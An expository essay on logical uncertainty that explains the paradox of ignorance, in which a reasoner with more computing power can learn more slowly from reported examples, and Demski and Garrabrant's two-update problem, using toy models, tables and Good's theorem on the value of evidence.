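# The Paradox of Ignorance in Logical Uncertainty: Why Proving a Theorem and Being Told of a Proof Can Change Beliefs Differently

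## What does it mean to be uncertain about a statement that logic already settles?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements that logic and computation settle but the reasoner has not worked out. For example, many mathematicians hold firm opinions about the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody has proved. A theory of logical uncertainty is meant to specify what degrees of belief such a reasoner should have and how they should change in response to a proof. The paradox of ignorance is a difficulty for that theory. In several models, finding a proof changes a reasoner's beliefs differently from being told of the same proof, and a reasoner that starts out knowing more can learn more slowly from being told.

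Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, considers the googolth (10^100th) digit of pi and, as most people would, gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10. Five of the ten are odd, so the probability that the digit is odd is about 1/2. The digit is fixed, and a program could compute it given enough time and hardware. No known theorem supports the 1/10 either, since it is an open question whether the digits of pi occur equally often in the long run. Still, 1/2 seems sensible, and someone who staked 99 to 1 on "odd" without computing anything would be making some kind of mistake. Number theorists reason the same way when they put the chance that a large number N is prime at about 1/ln N before testing any divisors. For a hundred-digit number, that is roughly 1 in 230.

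### Logical omniscience

Standard probability theory does not allow that 1/2. It gives probability 1 to whatever logic guarantees, and equal probabilities to logically equivalent statements. If the digit is odd, then "the digit is odd" follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so anyone certain of the axioms must give it probability 1. If the digit is even, they must give it probability 0. The theory assumes logical omniscience, which means that a reasoner already believes every logical consequence of its beliefs.

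LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* shows that a bettor who gives "odd" and "even" probability 1/2 each, and still draws every logical consequence, reaches an absurd result. Let Q be whichever of the two is false. The bettor doesn't know which one that is, but gives it probability 1/2. Q contradicts the axioms, and a contradiction implies everything, including that the bettor will win a billion dollars. So the bet appears to be worth at least half a billion. The bettor has applied logic without limit to the consequences of Q but cannot use it to tell whether Q is true. The bettor has to give up either the intermediate probability or the unlimited right to draw consequences.

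Ordinary scientific reasoning also relies on the assumption. To judge how far evidence e supports a hypothesis h, a Bayesian needs P(e | h), the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. According to LessWrong, this requires knowing what h implies. A physicist who cannot yet solve her theory's equations, for example, does not know what it predicts.

Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms are one of the standard foundations for personal probability, saw that a person who must risk money on a remote digit of pi can comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Hacking (2012), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, a reprint of a 1967 paper, starts from this problem. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, ask how to represent uncertainty so that one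 can learn just by thinking or computing. They find two strategies in the literature. One relaxes the rule that a reasoner who has probabilities for some statements must have them for every logical combination of those statements. The other, which goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, drops the requirement that a reasoner always use its total evidence. They themselves propose tolerating some incoherence and measuring it, roughly by how much a bookmaker could win for certain in proportion to the stakes.

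Hacking's approach was more direct. He required a person to give probability 1 to a logical truth only when she knows that it is one. What is possible *for her* replaces what is logically possible, and until she has computed the digit, both parities are possible for her. Gaifman (2004), in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*, addressed the same concern in arithmetic, using probabilities constrained only by the deductions a limited reasoner can make. Both approaches allow her to assign probability 1/2 to each parity. Neither by itself settles how her other probabilities should change when she learns another logical truth, and the problems in the later literature begin with that question.

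### Arithmetic, proof and the box

Stating the problem exactly requires a definite set of axioms. The usual choice is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. These consist of basic facts about zero, successor, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction. A proof in PA is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a program can check it line by line. A sentence is a theorem if it has a proof, refutable if its negation has one, and undecidable if neither has a proof.

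PA can describe computer programs, and it proves the output of every computation that halts. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) explains that the step-by-step record of the run can serve as the proof. PA therefore either proves or refutes "The googolth digit of pi is odd." Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a theory like PA, if consistent, also has undecidable sentences, which it can neither prove nor refute, and that one of them asserts the theory's own consistency.

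We can code proofs as numbers, so sentences about numbers can express claims about proofs. For any sentence φ, the arithmetical sentence □φ, read "φ is provable", means that some number codes a proof of φ in PA. We can then write the consistency of PA as ¬□(0=1), "there is no proof that 0 equals 1".

If PA proves φ, it also proves □φ, since checking a given proof is a finite calculation. But PA does not in general prove □φ → φ, "if φ is provable, then φ". If φ is 0=1, this implication amounts to the statement that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A mathematician who trusts PA infers φ from "there is a proof of φ" without noticing the step. In PA, however, φ and □φ are separate claims, and a probability assignment can treat them differently.

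### Coherence

Write P(φ) for the degree of belief in φ, ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not". The probability laws for sentences come down to this:

- P(φ) = P(φ∧ψ) + P(φ∧¬ψ) for all sentences φ and ψ.
- Every tautology gets probability 1.
- Every contradiction gets probability 0.

Yuan lists as a separate law that equivalent sentences get equal probabilities. An assignment that obeys these laws is coherent. Coherence is always relative to some logic. An assignment coherent relative to PA must give probability 1 to every theorem of PA, not only to tautologies, and 0 to every sentence PA refutes.

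If φ is a tautology, the first law gives P(ψ) + P(¬ψ) = 1. The laws also imply that a statement is never more probable than its consequences. If φ implies ψ, then φ∧¬ψ is a contradiction and has probability 0, so P(φ) = P(φ∧ψ), which cannot exceed P(ψ).

Coherence can also be pictured in terms of models. A model of a theory is a structure in which all the axioms hold, and in each model every sentence is either true or false. According to a theorem that Yuan credits to Haim Gaifman, an assignment is coherent relative to a theory exactly when there is a probability distribution over the theory's models such that P(φ) is the chance that φ is true in a randomly drawn model. It is easy to see that any such distribution satisfies the first law, because the models in which φ is true divide into those where ψ is also true and those where it is not, and the probabilities of the two groups add up to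 P(φ). Garrabrant and colleagues state the result in terms of complete consistent extensions, which are ways of adding sentences to the theory until every sentence can be proved or disproved, without contradiction. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues, 2012) develops the link between probabilities on sentences and probabilities on interpretations for higher-order logic, a richer language that can also express statements about functions of functions.

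A reasoner that is coherent relative to PA can be unsure only about which model of PA is the real one. PA has models with extra "numbers" beyond all the ordinary ones, and in some of these an extra number counts as the code of a proof that 0=1. The reasoner can give the consistency of PA a probability of, say, 0.9, and later rule out the models with such a number if it comes to believe that PA is consistent. It cannot be unsure about the googolth digit of pi, because that digit is the same in every model. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a coherent distribution as the state of knowledge that a reasoner could reach after thinking forever.

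### Why no program is coherent relative to PA

No program that always halts can answer "yes" to every theorem of PA and "no" to every refutable sentence, even if it may answer however it likes on the undecidable ones. *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, an essay on learning from proofs, states this fact by saying that the theorems and the refutable sentences are recursively inseparable. It follows that a coherent probability assignment P cannot be computable, because it would yield such a program. The program would compute P(φ) to within 1/4 and answer "yes" if the result is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. This would classify every theorem and refutable sentence correctly, since P gives theorems probability 1 and refutable sentences probability 0.

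If PA is consistent, no such program exists. Suppose a program S separates the two sets. A standard construction lets us write a second program D that contains S and a copy of its own code. D runs S on the sentence "D outputs 1", then outputs 0 if S returns "yes" and 1 if S returns "no". D always halts, so PA proves what it outputs. If S returns "yes", PA refutes the sentence and S should have returned "no". If S returns "no", PA proves the sentence and S should have returned "yes". So S fails on at least one sentence that PA settles.

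Any reasoner that a computer could run must therefore approximate. Garrabrant and colleagues define an approximation scheme as a program that takes a stage n and a sentence φ and returns a number, its estimate at that stage. In 2012, Abram Demski had proposed looking for schemes whose estimates for each sentence converge to a coherent assignment. Convergence alone is a weak demand, because a scheme could put "the googolth digit is odd" at 0.001 until it computes the digit, then jump to the right answer, and still be coherent in the limit. *Inductive Coherence* therefore adds a requirement. If a fast program can list pairs of mutually exclusive sentences, such as "f(n) = 0" and "f(n) = 1" for a slow computation f, the estimates for such a pair should come to add up to at most 1 well before anyone can run f. A later criterion, in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues,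 2016), guarantees the familiar probability of about 1/10 that a sufficiently distant digit of pi has a given value.

### Conditioning, with small numbers

The standard Bayesian way to learn is conditioning. When the reasoner learns e, it replaces P(φ) with P(φ | e) = P(φ∧e)/P(e). In terms of models, the reasoner rules out every model where e is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they again sum to 1.

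The philosopher David Corfield gives a mathematical example in a comment on Yuan's essay. You have derived a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, in terms of the height and the two radii, but you are not sure of the algebra. The formula gives the right answer for a cylinder, where the radii are equal, so you are 50% confident in it. A friend tells you that it also gives the right area for a flat ring, where the height is zero. Let F be "the formula is correct" and A be "it is right for the ring". A correct formula must be right for the ring, and Corfield puts the probability that the formula is wrong but happens to get the ring right at 0.1.

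| Case | Before | After learning A |
|---|---|---|
| F true, A true | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| F true, A false | 0 | 0 |
| F false, A true | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| F false, A false | 0.4 | 0 |

Confidence in the formula rises from 50% to 0.5/0.6, about 83%. The odds form of the rule gives the same result in a way that is often easier to use:

P(F | A) / P(¬F | A) = P(F) / P(¬F) × P(A | F) / P(A | ¬F)

The odds on F start at 1 to 1. A is certain if the formula is right and has probability 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 if it is wrong. The ratio of these probabilities is 1/0.2 = 5, so the new odds are 5 to 1, which again gives F a probability of 5/6. Evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that the evidence is more likely under that hypothesis than under the alternative.

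This example is natural but slightly illegitimate, because whether the formula gets the ring right is itself a mathematical fact that a few lines of algebra would settle. A reasoner coherent relative to all of geometry would already have known it and learned nothing from the friend. Corfield's probabilities are coherent only relative to a weaker logic, which includes the fact that F implies A and not much else. Deliberately choosing a weaker logic is one way around the impossibility result. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* requires coherence only relative to GLS, a decidable logic of the true general principles about provability in PA.

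### Two ways for a proof to arrive

You could also have done the algebra yourself. Yuan distinguishes two ways any reasoner can change its beliefs. It can condition on a new belief, such as the consistency of PA, or it can change its mind only by thinking longer and proving more.

An internal proof is one that the reasoner's own theorem prover finds and that is used to calculate the reasoner's probabilities. For example, in Demski's scheme, the estimates at stage n give probability 1 to every theorem with a proof of length n or less. When the prover reaches a new theorem, the reasoner recalculates its probabilities from scratch, taking that theorem as given. An external proof is one the reasoner learns of by observation, whether it sees the full proof on paper or hears about it from a friend. The reasoner then conditions on that observation, which means it takes its old probabilities, removes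 the cases the observation excludes and rescales the rest.

Conditioning on A and recalculating with A as a given generally lead to different probabilities for F, even though both remove the cases in the table where A is false. This is the two-update problem. It arises because conditioning preserves the 5 to 1 ratio between the two remaining cases, while a fresh calculation can change it.

The external route also leaves open what exactly the reasoner conditions on. You observed your friend *saying* that the formula works for the ring, but the table treats this as observing A. Someone who reads in a journal that φ has a proof has learned something closer to □φ than to φ. PA does not in general prove that □φ implies φ, so the resulting probabilities can depend on whether the reasoner conditions on □φ or on φ.

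## What is the paradox of ignorance?

Paul Christiano described the paradox in 2014, in section 6.1.5 of his report *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics*. The report proposes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and updates them on observations. According to the abstract in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report*, the main difficulty is to relax the requirement of logical consistency enough that a limited reasoner can meet it, while still allowing the reasoner to draw useful inferences and learn from evidence. A limited reasoner may, for example, give A a higher probability than B because it has not yet proved that A implies B. Two reasoners with the same prior and axioms can therefore assign different probabilities because one has had time to prove more.

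In Christiano's scenario, two such reasoners want to know whether every number x has some property φ, written ∀x φ(x). One has a lot of computing power and the other has little. Both can use a machine that computes whether φ(x) holds for any x they choose, but the machine gets slower as x grows. The general statement is true, but PA cannot prove it. PA does prove each case φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, since a finite computation can verify each one.

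*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* uses the series "PA is consistent on proofs of length up to n" as an example of such sentences. Each one can be proved by listing all proofs up to length n and checking that none reaches a contradiction. The statement that every sentence in the series is true amounts to the consistency of PA, which PA cannot prove if it is consistent. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, so a machine that checks them all slows down quickly.

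The reasoner with more computing power has already proved the small cases for itself, so it gives them probability 1. When the machine reports that φ(3) holds, the report rules out nothing that this reasoner still thought possible, so conditioning on it changes nothing. This is paradoxical because one would expect the reasoner with more computing power to do better. *Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values*, a later discussion of the scenario, compares the resources the two reasoners need. The weaker one finds each small case surprising and can form a reasonable view of the general statement from a few queries that take few resources, while the stronger one has to query harder cases, which take more.

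Both conditions on the general statement matter. If PA could prove it, the stronger reasoner might find the proof while the weaker one was still collecting examples. If it were false and had a small counterexample, the stronger reasoner would probably find that first too. The stronger reasoner is at a disadvantage only when proof cannot settle the question and the evidence has to come from examples.

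### A toy model

Let H be the general statement ∀x φ(x), with cases numbered from 1. Suppose both reasoners start with P(H) = 0.1. If H is true, every case holds. If H is false, assume each case holds independently with probability 1/2. This is a crude model of arithmetic, but it makes the effect easy to calculate.

The odds on H start at 1 to 9. A case that holds was certain if H is true and had probability 1/2 if H is false, so each one the reasoner observes doubles the odds. After five cases the odds are 32 to 9, which gives

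P(H | first five cases hold) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/32) ≈ 0.78.

The stronger reasoner has proved cases 1 to 5, so it gives each of them probability 1, but it still gives H probability 0.1. It therefore learns nothing from the machine's first five reports and needs cases 6 to 10 to get the same five doublings. Suppose the machine takes 2^x seconds to compute case x.

| New cases observed | P(H) | Weaker reasoner's machine time (seconds) | Stronger reasoner's machine time (seconds) |
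|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 2 | 64 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 6 | 192 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 14 | 448 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 30 | 960 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 62 | 1,984 |

The weaker reasoner reaches 0.78 in about a minute and the stronger one in 33 minutes. Each additional case that the stronger reasoner proves in advance doubles the time it needs. If it had proved the first twenty, it would need cases 21 to 25, which take the machine about two years. Proving the harder cases itself wouldn't help, because under the same rule they too would go to probability 1 and leave the probability of H unchanged. It has to see the machine's result for a case before its own prover proves that case.

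The coin tosses also show how often this happens. Under the shared prior, the chance that the first five cases all hold is 0.1 + 0.9/32, or about 13%. In the other 87% of cases, the stronger reasoner finds a counterexample among them and knows that H is false before the machine starts. So the stronger reasoner is worse off only when the early examples support H.

### The premise that does the work

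When the reasoner proves a case, the model requires the probability of that case to rise to 1 and the probability of H to stay the same. A reasoner that trusts its own proofs can hardly avoid the first requirement, but the second causes all the problems.

Abram Demski isolated this premise in a comment on *Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values*. He compares two priors that give the general statement the same probability. The prior p1 is unsure about the cases φ(x1) and φ(x2), while p2 is certain of both. To get p2 from p1, one has to make the two cases certain and also weaken their connection to the generalisation. Conditioning on the cases, the obvious way to add the two facts to p1, would raise the probability of the general statement. With the toy numbers, the probability of H conditional on the two cases is 0.31 under p1 and 0.1 under p2.

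p2 is consistent with the probability laws, which require that H be no more probable than any of its consequences, since 0.1 is well below 1. A reasoner can therefore be coherent relative to everything it has proved and still be in the stronger reasoner's position. It is disputed whether the reasoner has made a mistake in weakening the connection, and one side holds that it has good reason to give H less credence.

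Demski also pointed out that the scenario relies on an informal idea of what makes one prior "more ignorant" than another. He asked whether, by a proper measure of accuracy, the more accurate prior could become the less accurate one after updating. This happens in the toy model under the Brier score, which squares the gap between each probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false) and adds up the results, so lower is better. If H is true and both reasoners are scored on H and the first ten cases, the weaker reasoner scores 2.84 and the stronger one 1.82 before they use the machine. After the machine shows them cases 1 to 5, the weaker one scores 0.11 and the stronger one still scores 1.82.

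Christiano suggested several possible ways out. One is that the second half of the premise is false for a well-built reasoner. When such a reasoner improves its approximation to the prior by proving a new case, H might go up by as much as if it had conditioned on the machine's report that the case holds. In the toy model, the stronger reasoner would then have H at 0.78 before it used the machine. If it then watched cases 6 to 10, H would reach 0.99, and extra computing power would be an advantage, as one would expect. The two-update problem makes this harder to arrange than it sounds.

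In *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, Demski attributes the oddity to the same difference between updating on an external theorem prover and updating on an internal one, and proposes a prior meant to remove it. *The two update problem part 2* says that updates on proofs perhaps should not be Bayesian, but that Christiano's scenario suggests departing from Bayes' rule will cause problems. A well-known theorem describes what a reasoner gains by following Bayes' rule.

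### Good's theorem

The theorem answers an old question about why more evidence is better. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the question's modern form to a challenge that the philosopher A. J. Ayer published in 1957. Suppose you are thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse. Its probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it differs from its probability given everything you know about the race. If a probability is just a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence, both numbers are correct. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to base the bet on the second.

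I. J. Good replied in a three-page note in 1967. He proved that a reasoner who maximises expected utility and updates by conditioning never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before deciding. Savage had proved a version of this in 1954, and Torsell finds a closely related argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched one in two manuscript pages in the 1920s.

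The proof is short. Let s range over the possible states of the world, e over the possible results of an observation and A over the available acts, and let U(A, s) be the utility of doing A in state s. Define

f(A, e) = Σ_s P(s∧e) × U(A, s),

which is the part of A's expected utility that comes from the states where the result is e.

- If the reasoner decides now, it has to choose one act for all results. The best it can get is max_A Σ_e f(A, e).
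- If it looks first and sees e, it conditions on e and chooses the act with the highest value of Σ_s P(s | e) × U(A, s). Seen from beforehand, that result has weight P(e), and P(e) × P(s | e) = P(s∧e). So looking first is worth Σ_e max_A f(A, e).

The second quantity can't be smaller than the first, because choosing the best act separately for each result is at least as good as choosing one act for all of them. It is larger unless a single act is best whatever the result. The theorem is about expectations, so a particular observation can still be misleading and lead to a worse choice.

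Suppose someone offers the weaker reasoner a ticket for $50 that pays $100 if H is true, to be settled by a mathematician who works from stronger axioms than PA. At a probability of 0.1, the ticket is worth $10, so the reasoner declines and gains nothing. Now suppose it can watch the machine compute the first five cases for free before deciding. All five hold with probability 0.128, in which case the ticket is worth about $78.05 and the reasoner buys it for an expected profit of about $28.05. Otherwise it declines. The free look is therefore worth 0.128 × $28.05, or $3.59.

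Suppose instead that the reasoner first proves or refutes the five cases itself, for free, and keeps its probability for H at 0.1 if they all hold. It can still watch the machine for free afterwards, but would learn nothing new. If all five cases hold, it values the ticket at $10 and declines it. It also declines if one of them fails, so its expected gain is zero. Judged by its original prior, doing the computation first lowered its expected gain by $3.59.

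The computation does no harm on this ticket by itself, because the reasoner would have declined without the machine anyway. But the reasoner loses the chance to learn from the machine later.

This does not contradict Good's theorem, since the proof assumes that after seeing e the reasoner chooses using P(s | e). When e is "all five cases hold", P(H | e) is 0.78, but the reasoner that has done its own computing chooses using 0.1. The proof's step from P(e) × P(s | e) to P(s∧e) then no longer describes what the reasoner will do. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, states the original theorem only for a decision maker who conditions on propositions learned for certain. He extends it to evidence that only makes a proposition more or less probable, but his extension still fixes how the other probabilities must change in response.

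Skyrms illustrates the theorem's assumptions with a few odd examples. In one, taken from an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and is sure that it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to check. His test violates the assumption that looking does not change the thing one cares about. Computing φ(3) doesn't change φ(3), so the stronger reasoner satisfies that assumption. Another example is closer to the reasoner's situation. A prisoner believes that his captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him condition on the opposite of whatever he observes. He has no reason to welcome an experiment, even an easy one, because he cannot count on himself to use the result properly. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* also argues that the conclusion fails without the proof's presuppositions.

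A version of the theorem applies to reasoners who learn by thought alone. Good called probabilities that change in this way "dynamic probabilities", and Skyrms shows that the result holds without any assumption about what causes the change. The reasoner only has to regard the coming change as a learning experience, which means that if it supposes its probability for H will end up at r, its present probability for H on that supposition is also r. Its present probability for H must therefore equal the average of the values it might end up with, weighted by how likely each one is.

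The stronger reasoner fails this test before it proves anything, provided it knows how it will treat its own proofs. It will end up assigning H a probability of 0.1 if the first five cases hold, which has probability 0.128, and 0 if any of them fails. These average to about 0.013, far below the 0.1 it starts with. Given that it will end up at 0.1, its current probability for H is 0.78, so it can foresee that its later self will have too little confidence in H if the five cases hold. If it conditioned on the five cases instead, it would end up at 0.78 with probability 0.128 and at 0 otherwise, which averages to exactly 0.1.

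## Why does a proof the reasoner finds act differently from a proof it is told about?

The stronger reasoner would avoid this trouble if it conditioned on each case it proved. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant found this hard to arrange when they looked for good ways to assign probabilities to unproved sentences. In every method they devised, the reasoner used its own proofs in some way other than conditioning.

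Demski describes the problem in *The two update problem part 1*. He and Garrabrant were studying logical priors. A logical prior is a rule that takes a set of axioms, called the base theory, and gives every sentence a probability, including sentences the axioms neither prove nor refute. P_T(ψ) is the probability of ψ when the base theory is T, and P_∅(ψ) is its probability when there are no axioms. They required each P_T to be coherent and to give the axioms in T probability 1, and they wanted a program to be able to approximate it.

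A reasoner with a logical prior can become certain of a new sentence φ in two ways:

- It can add φ to the axioms and apply the rule afresh. The probability of ψ is then P_{T+φ}(ψ), where T+φ is T with φ as an extra axiom.
- It can keep T as it is and condition on φ. The probability of ψ is then P_T(ψ | φ).

Demski noticed that these two numbers generally differ for one of his own priors. He and Garrabrant then found the same difference in all the other priors they came up with.

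### The Demski prior

Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, builds a complete set of beliefs by drawing sentences at random. The procedure is:

1. Start a list with the axioms of the base theory. If there are none, the list starts empty.
2. Draw a sentence at random from a fixed distribution that gives every sentence some chance.
3. If the sentence is consistent with everything on the list, add it. If not, throw it away.
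4. Go back to step 2 and continue forever.

The probability of φ is the chance that φ is eventually added to the list. Demski draws sentences from a simple random grammar, which favours short ones. In *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a note from a December 2013 workshop, Hahn makes the chance of drawing a sentence proportional to 2^(−length).

These probabilities are coherent. A theorem never contradicts a consistent list, so the process adds it as soon as it draws it, and it has probability 1. The process never adds a contradiction, so contradictions have probability 0. For any other φ, the process eventually draws both φ and ¬φ, and at least one of them is consistent with the list, so every list ends up with exactly one of the two. Likewise, a list that contains φ ends up with exactly one of φ∧ψ and φ∧¬ψ, so P(φ) = P(φ∧ψ) + P(φ∧¬ψ). Any sentence consistent with the base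 theory might be the first one drawn, so it has positive probability, and only theorems of the base theory have probability 1.

Nobody can run this procedure exactly, because no program can always tell whether a list of sentences is consistent. But we can work out small cases by hand.

### An example with five sentences

Let A and B be two unrelated sentences. Suppose there are no axioms and the process draws only from A, ¬A, B, ¬B and A→B, each with probability 1/5. The last one, "if A then B", is false only when A is true and B is false. TF denotes that case, TT denotes the case where both are true, and so on.

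Say the process draws A first. It will then throw away ¬A, and drawing A again changes nothing. Whichever of B, ¬B and A→B comes next settles B. Two of these make B true, since A and A→B together imply B, so TT has probability 2/3 and TF has 1/3.

If A→B comes first, the next sentence that matters is equally likely to be A, ¬A, B or ¬B. A forces B to be true, and ¬B forces A to be false. ¬A leaves B open and B leaves A open, and the open sentence is then equally likely to be true or false. TT therefore has probability 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. The other rows work the same way.

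| First sentence drawn | TT | TF | FT | FF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| ¬A | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| ¬B | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| A→B | 3/8 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Average of the five rows | 37/120 | 16/120 | 30/120 | 37/120 |

The probability of A is (37 + 16)/120 = 53/120, or about 0.442.

Suppose the reasoner becomes certain of A→B. If it conditions on this, it removes TF and rescales the rest. The remaining cases add up to 104/120, so the new probability of A is 37/104, about 0.356. If it takes A→B as an axiom instead, the list starts with A→B on it, as in the fifth row, and the probability of A is 3/8, or 0.375.

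The two numbers differ, but both are lower than 0.442, as they should be, because A→B is certain to hold if A is false but not if A is true.

### Where the difference comes from

*The two update problem monotonicity* uses a proof about the Demski prior to show why finding a proof and being told of one have different effects. The proof compares two runs of the same random sequence of draws, one without the new axiom and one with it.

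Imagine 120 runs without axioms that come out in exactly the proportions above. A→B ends up true in 104 of them. These runs would have ended the same way if A→B had been on the list from the start, because every sentence added to the list is consistent with A→B, and every rejected sentence would still be rejected.

The other 16 runs end with A true and B false. Conditioning discards them, while adding the axiom reruns them with A→B in place. In 8 of them the process drew A before ¬B, so A now forces B to be true and the run ends in TT. In the other 8 it drew ¬B first, which now forces A to be false, so the run ends in FF.

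| Case | Runs without axioms | Runs left after conditioning on A→B | Runs with A→B as an axiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| TT | 37 | 37 | 45 |
| TF | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| FT | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| FF | 37 | 37 | 45 |
| Total | 120 | 104 | 120 |
| Share with A true | 0.442 | 0.356 | 0.375 |

Conditioning keeps the ratio of TT to FT at 37 to 30. The axiom changes it to 45 to 30.

The difference also shows up in the first draw. Before the reasoner learns anything, each of the five sentences came first in 24 of the 120 runs. Conditioning on A→B removes 8 of the runs that began with A and none of those that began with ¬A, so the process is now more likely to have begun with ¬A (24 runs in 104) than with A (16 in 104). After a first draw of A, ¬B might have come next and ruled out A→B, so the survival of A→B is some evidence that A was not drawn first. When A→B is an axiom, no draw can rule it out, so its truth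 carries no information about the first draw, and all five sentences remain equally likely to have come first.

This accounts for the whole difference, because the two methods agree on the probability of A once the first draw is fixed. If the first draw is B, for example, both give 1/2. Conditioning takes into account what the process drew before A→B began to constrain it, and a fresh calculation does not. In Demski's paper, the order of the draws is only a device for generating probabilities. A later essay, *An Untrollable Mathematician*, treats it as the order in which the reasoner learns of proofs.

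### A larger gap

The gap can be much larger than 0.02 when the sentences are a general statement and its cases, as in Christiano's scenario.

Let H be the general statement and C1 to C5 five of its cases. The axioms say that H implies each case. The process draws uniformly from these six sentences and their negations. Suppose n of the cases are still open, and H is too. Then 2n + 2 sentences can still make a difference. One is H itself. Another n are cases that might turn out true, which would leave n − 1 open. The remaining n + 1 are ¬H and the negated cases, and any of these rules H out. So the probability h(n) of H satisfies

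h(n) = (1 + n × h(n−1)) / (2n + 2), with h(0) = 1/2.

This gives H a probability of 3/8 for one case and 21/128, about 0.16, for five. The probability is low because H must be added to the list before any counterexample is. By a similar calculation, the chance that all five cases hold and H is false is 2/128.

If someone tells the reasoner that all five cases hold and it conditions on this, the probability of H rises to 21/23, or about 0.91. If it proves the five cases and takes them as axioms, only H and ¬H are left to draw, and the probability of H is 1/2. Out of 128 runs, conditioning keeps 23, and H is true in 21 of those. Adding the axioms keeps the other 105 as well, of which 43 end with H true and 62 with H false, so H is true in 64 of the 128.

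The reasoner that proves the cases becomes more confident in H, unlike the stronger reasoner in the earlier toy model, but its confidence rises less than half as much as that of the reasoner that is told about them. The full prior also contains many other sentences, which makes generalising harder. Demski points out that even an unlimited number of confirmed cases does not bring the probability of the general statement to 1.

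### How the problem shows up in a proof search

So far the reasoner has chosen whether to treat A→B as an axiom. In practice, a reasoner's axioms are fixed, and it gradually finds out what follows from them. The two-update problem also appears in this case, which is closer to the difference between finding a proof and being told of one.

Because the exact prior can't be computed, Demski gives a program that approximates it. To estimate the probability of A, the program builds many random lists of sentences. Each time it adds a sentence to a list, it searches for a contradiction for a fixed time t. If it finds one, it deletes the new sentence and draws another. When the list contains A or ¬A, the program records which one and starts a new list with a slightly larger t. The share of lists with A approaches the true prior probability, because the program will find any given contradiction once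 t is large enough.

Suppose that A→B is a theorem with a long proof, and that the program draws from the same five sentences as before. While t is too small to find the proof, the program accepts lists that contain both A and ¬B. It treats A→B as a sentence that could be false, and its estimate for A tends towards 53/120. Once t is large enough, the program detects that A and ¬B contradict each other. If ¬B is on the list and it draws A, it deletes A and keeps drawing until it gets ¬A. Its lists then come out as if A→B had been an axiom from the start, and the estimate moves to 3/8. A reasoner that was still at 53/120 and was told that A→B is true would instead condition on it and arrive at 37/104.

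The two methods disagree only because conditioning discards whole lists, while the program with the longer search deletes single sentences. Suppose the program kept its short search, continued each list until it had settled both A and B, and then discarded every list that contained both A and ¬B. It would discard the same 16 runs in 120 that conditioning discards and arrive at 37/104. With the longer search, the actual program keeps those runs. In half of them it draws A before ¬B, stops at A, and counts the list for A. In the other half it draws ¬B first, deletes A when A comes up, and ends with ¬A.

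If the process started again from nothing at every contradiction, it could never build a complete set of beliefs. It eventually draws every sentence, including both A and ¬A, so every sequence of draws runs into a contradiction. The event "no draw ever contradicts the earlier ones" therefore has probability zero, and one cannot condition on it by dividing by its probability. The process has to repair some contradictions along the way, and that repair is the step that isn't Bayesian.

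Demski calls this step "incorporation" and says it took a different form in each of the priors he and Garrabrant considered, but never looked like conditioning. He admits that it is harder to define precisely than the difference between adding an axiom and conditioning on it, though he believes the two are the same problem. *The two update problem part 3* finds it again in a modified Demski prior, which still builds its beliefs by repeated draws but draws the output of random programs instead of single sentences.

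With Demski's prior, a mathematician who adopts new axioms and updates by Bayes' rule ends up with different beliefs than if she had started with those axioms. This problem was easy to miss. Updating by Bayes' rule is a reasonable thing to want, and Hahn takes it for granted in a workshop note that discusses the prior in detail.

### Can one define the problem away?

If the trouble is that P_{T+φ} and P_T(· | φ) differ, one could simply define them to be the same. Start with the prior for no axioms, and for any finite set of axioms T let

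P_T(ψ) = P_∅(ψ | T),

where conditioning on T means conditioning on the conjunction of its axioms. Adding φ to T then means conditioning P_∅ on T and φ together, which is the same as conditioning on T first and on φ afterwards. In the example, taking A→B as an axiom would now give A the probability 37/104 by definition, and 3/8 would play no role.

*The two update problem part 1* calls this an "ad-hoc patch". The new definition settles what happens when the reasoner is given an extra axiom, but it doesn't change how the reasoner handles its own proofs. Even with no axioms, some theorems of pure logic have long proofs, and a program that approximates P_∅ has to find them. If A→B is one of these theorems, the program still starts near 53/120 and ends near 3/8, while a reasoner that is told of the theorem still goes to 37/104. The patch makes the formal statement of the problem true by convention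 but doesn't change the behaviour that worried Demski and Garrabrant.

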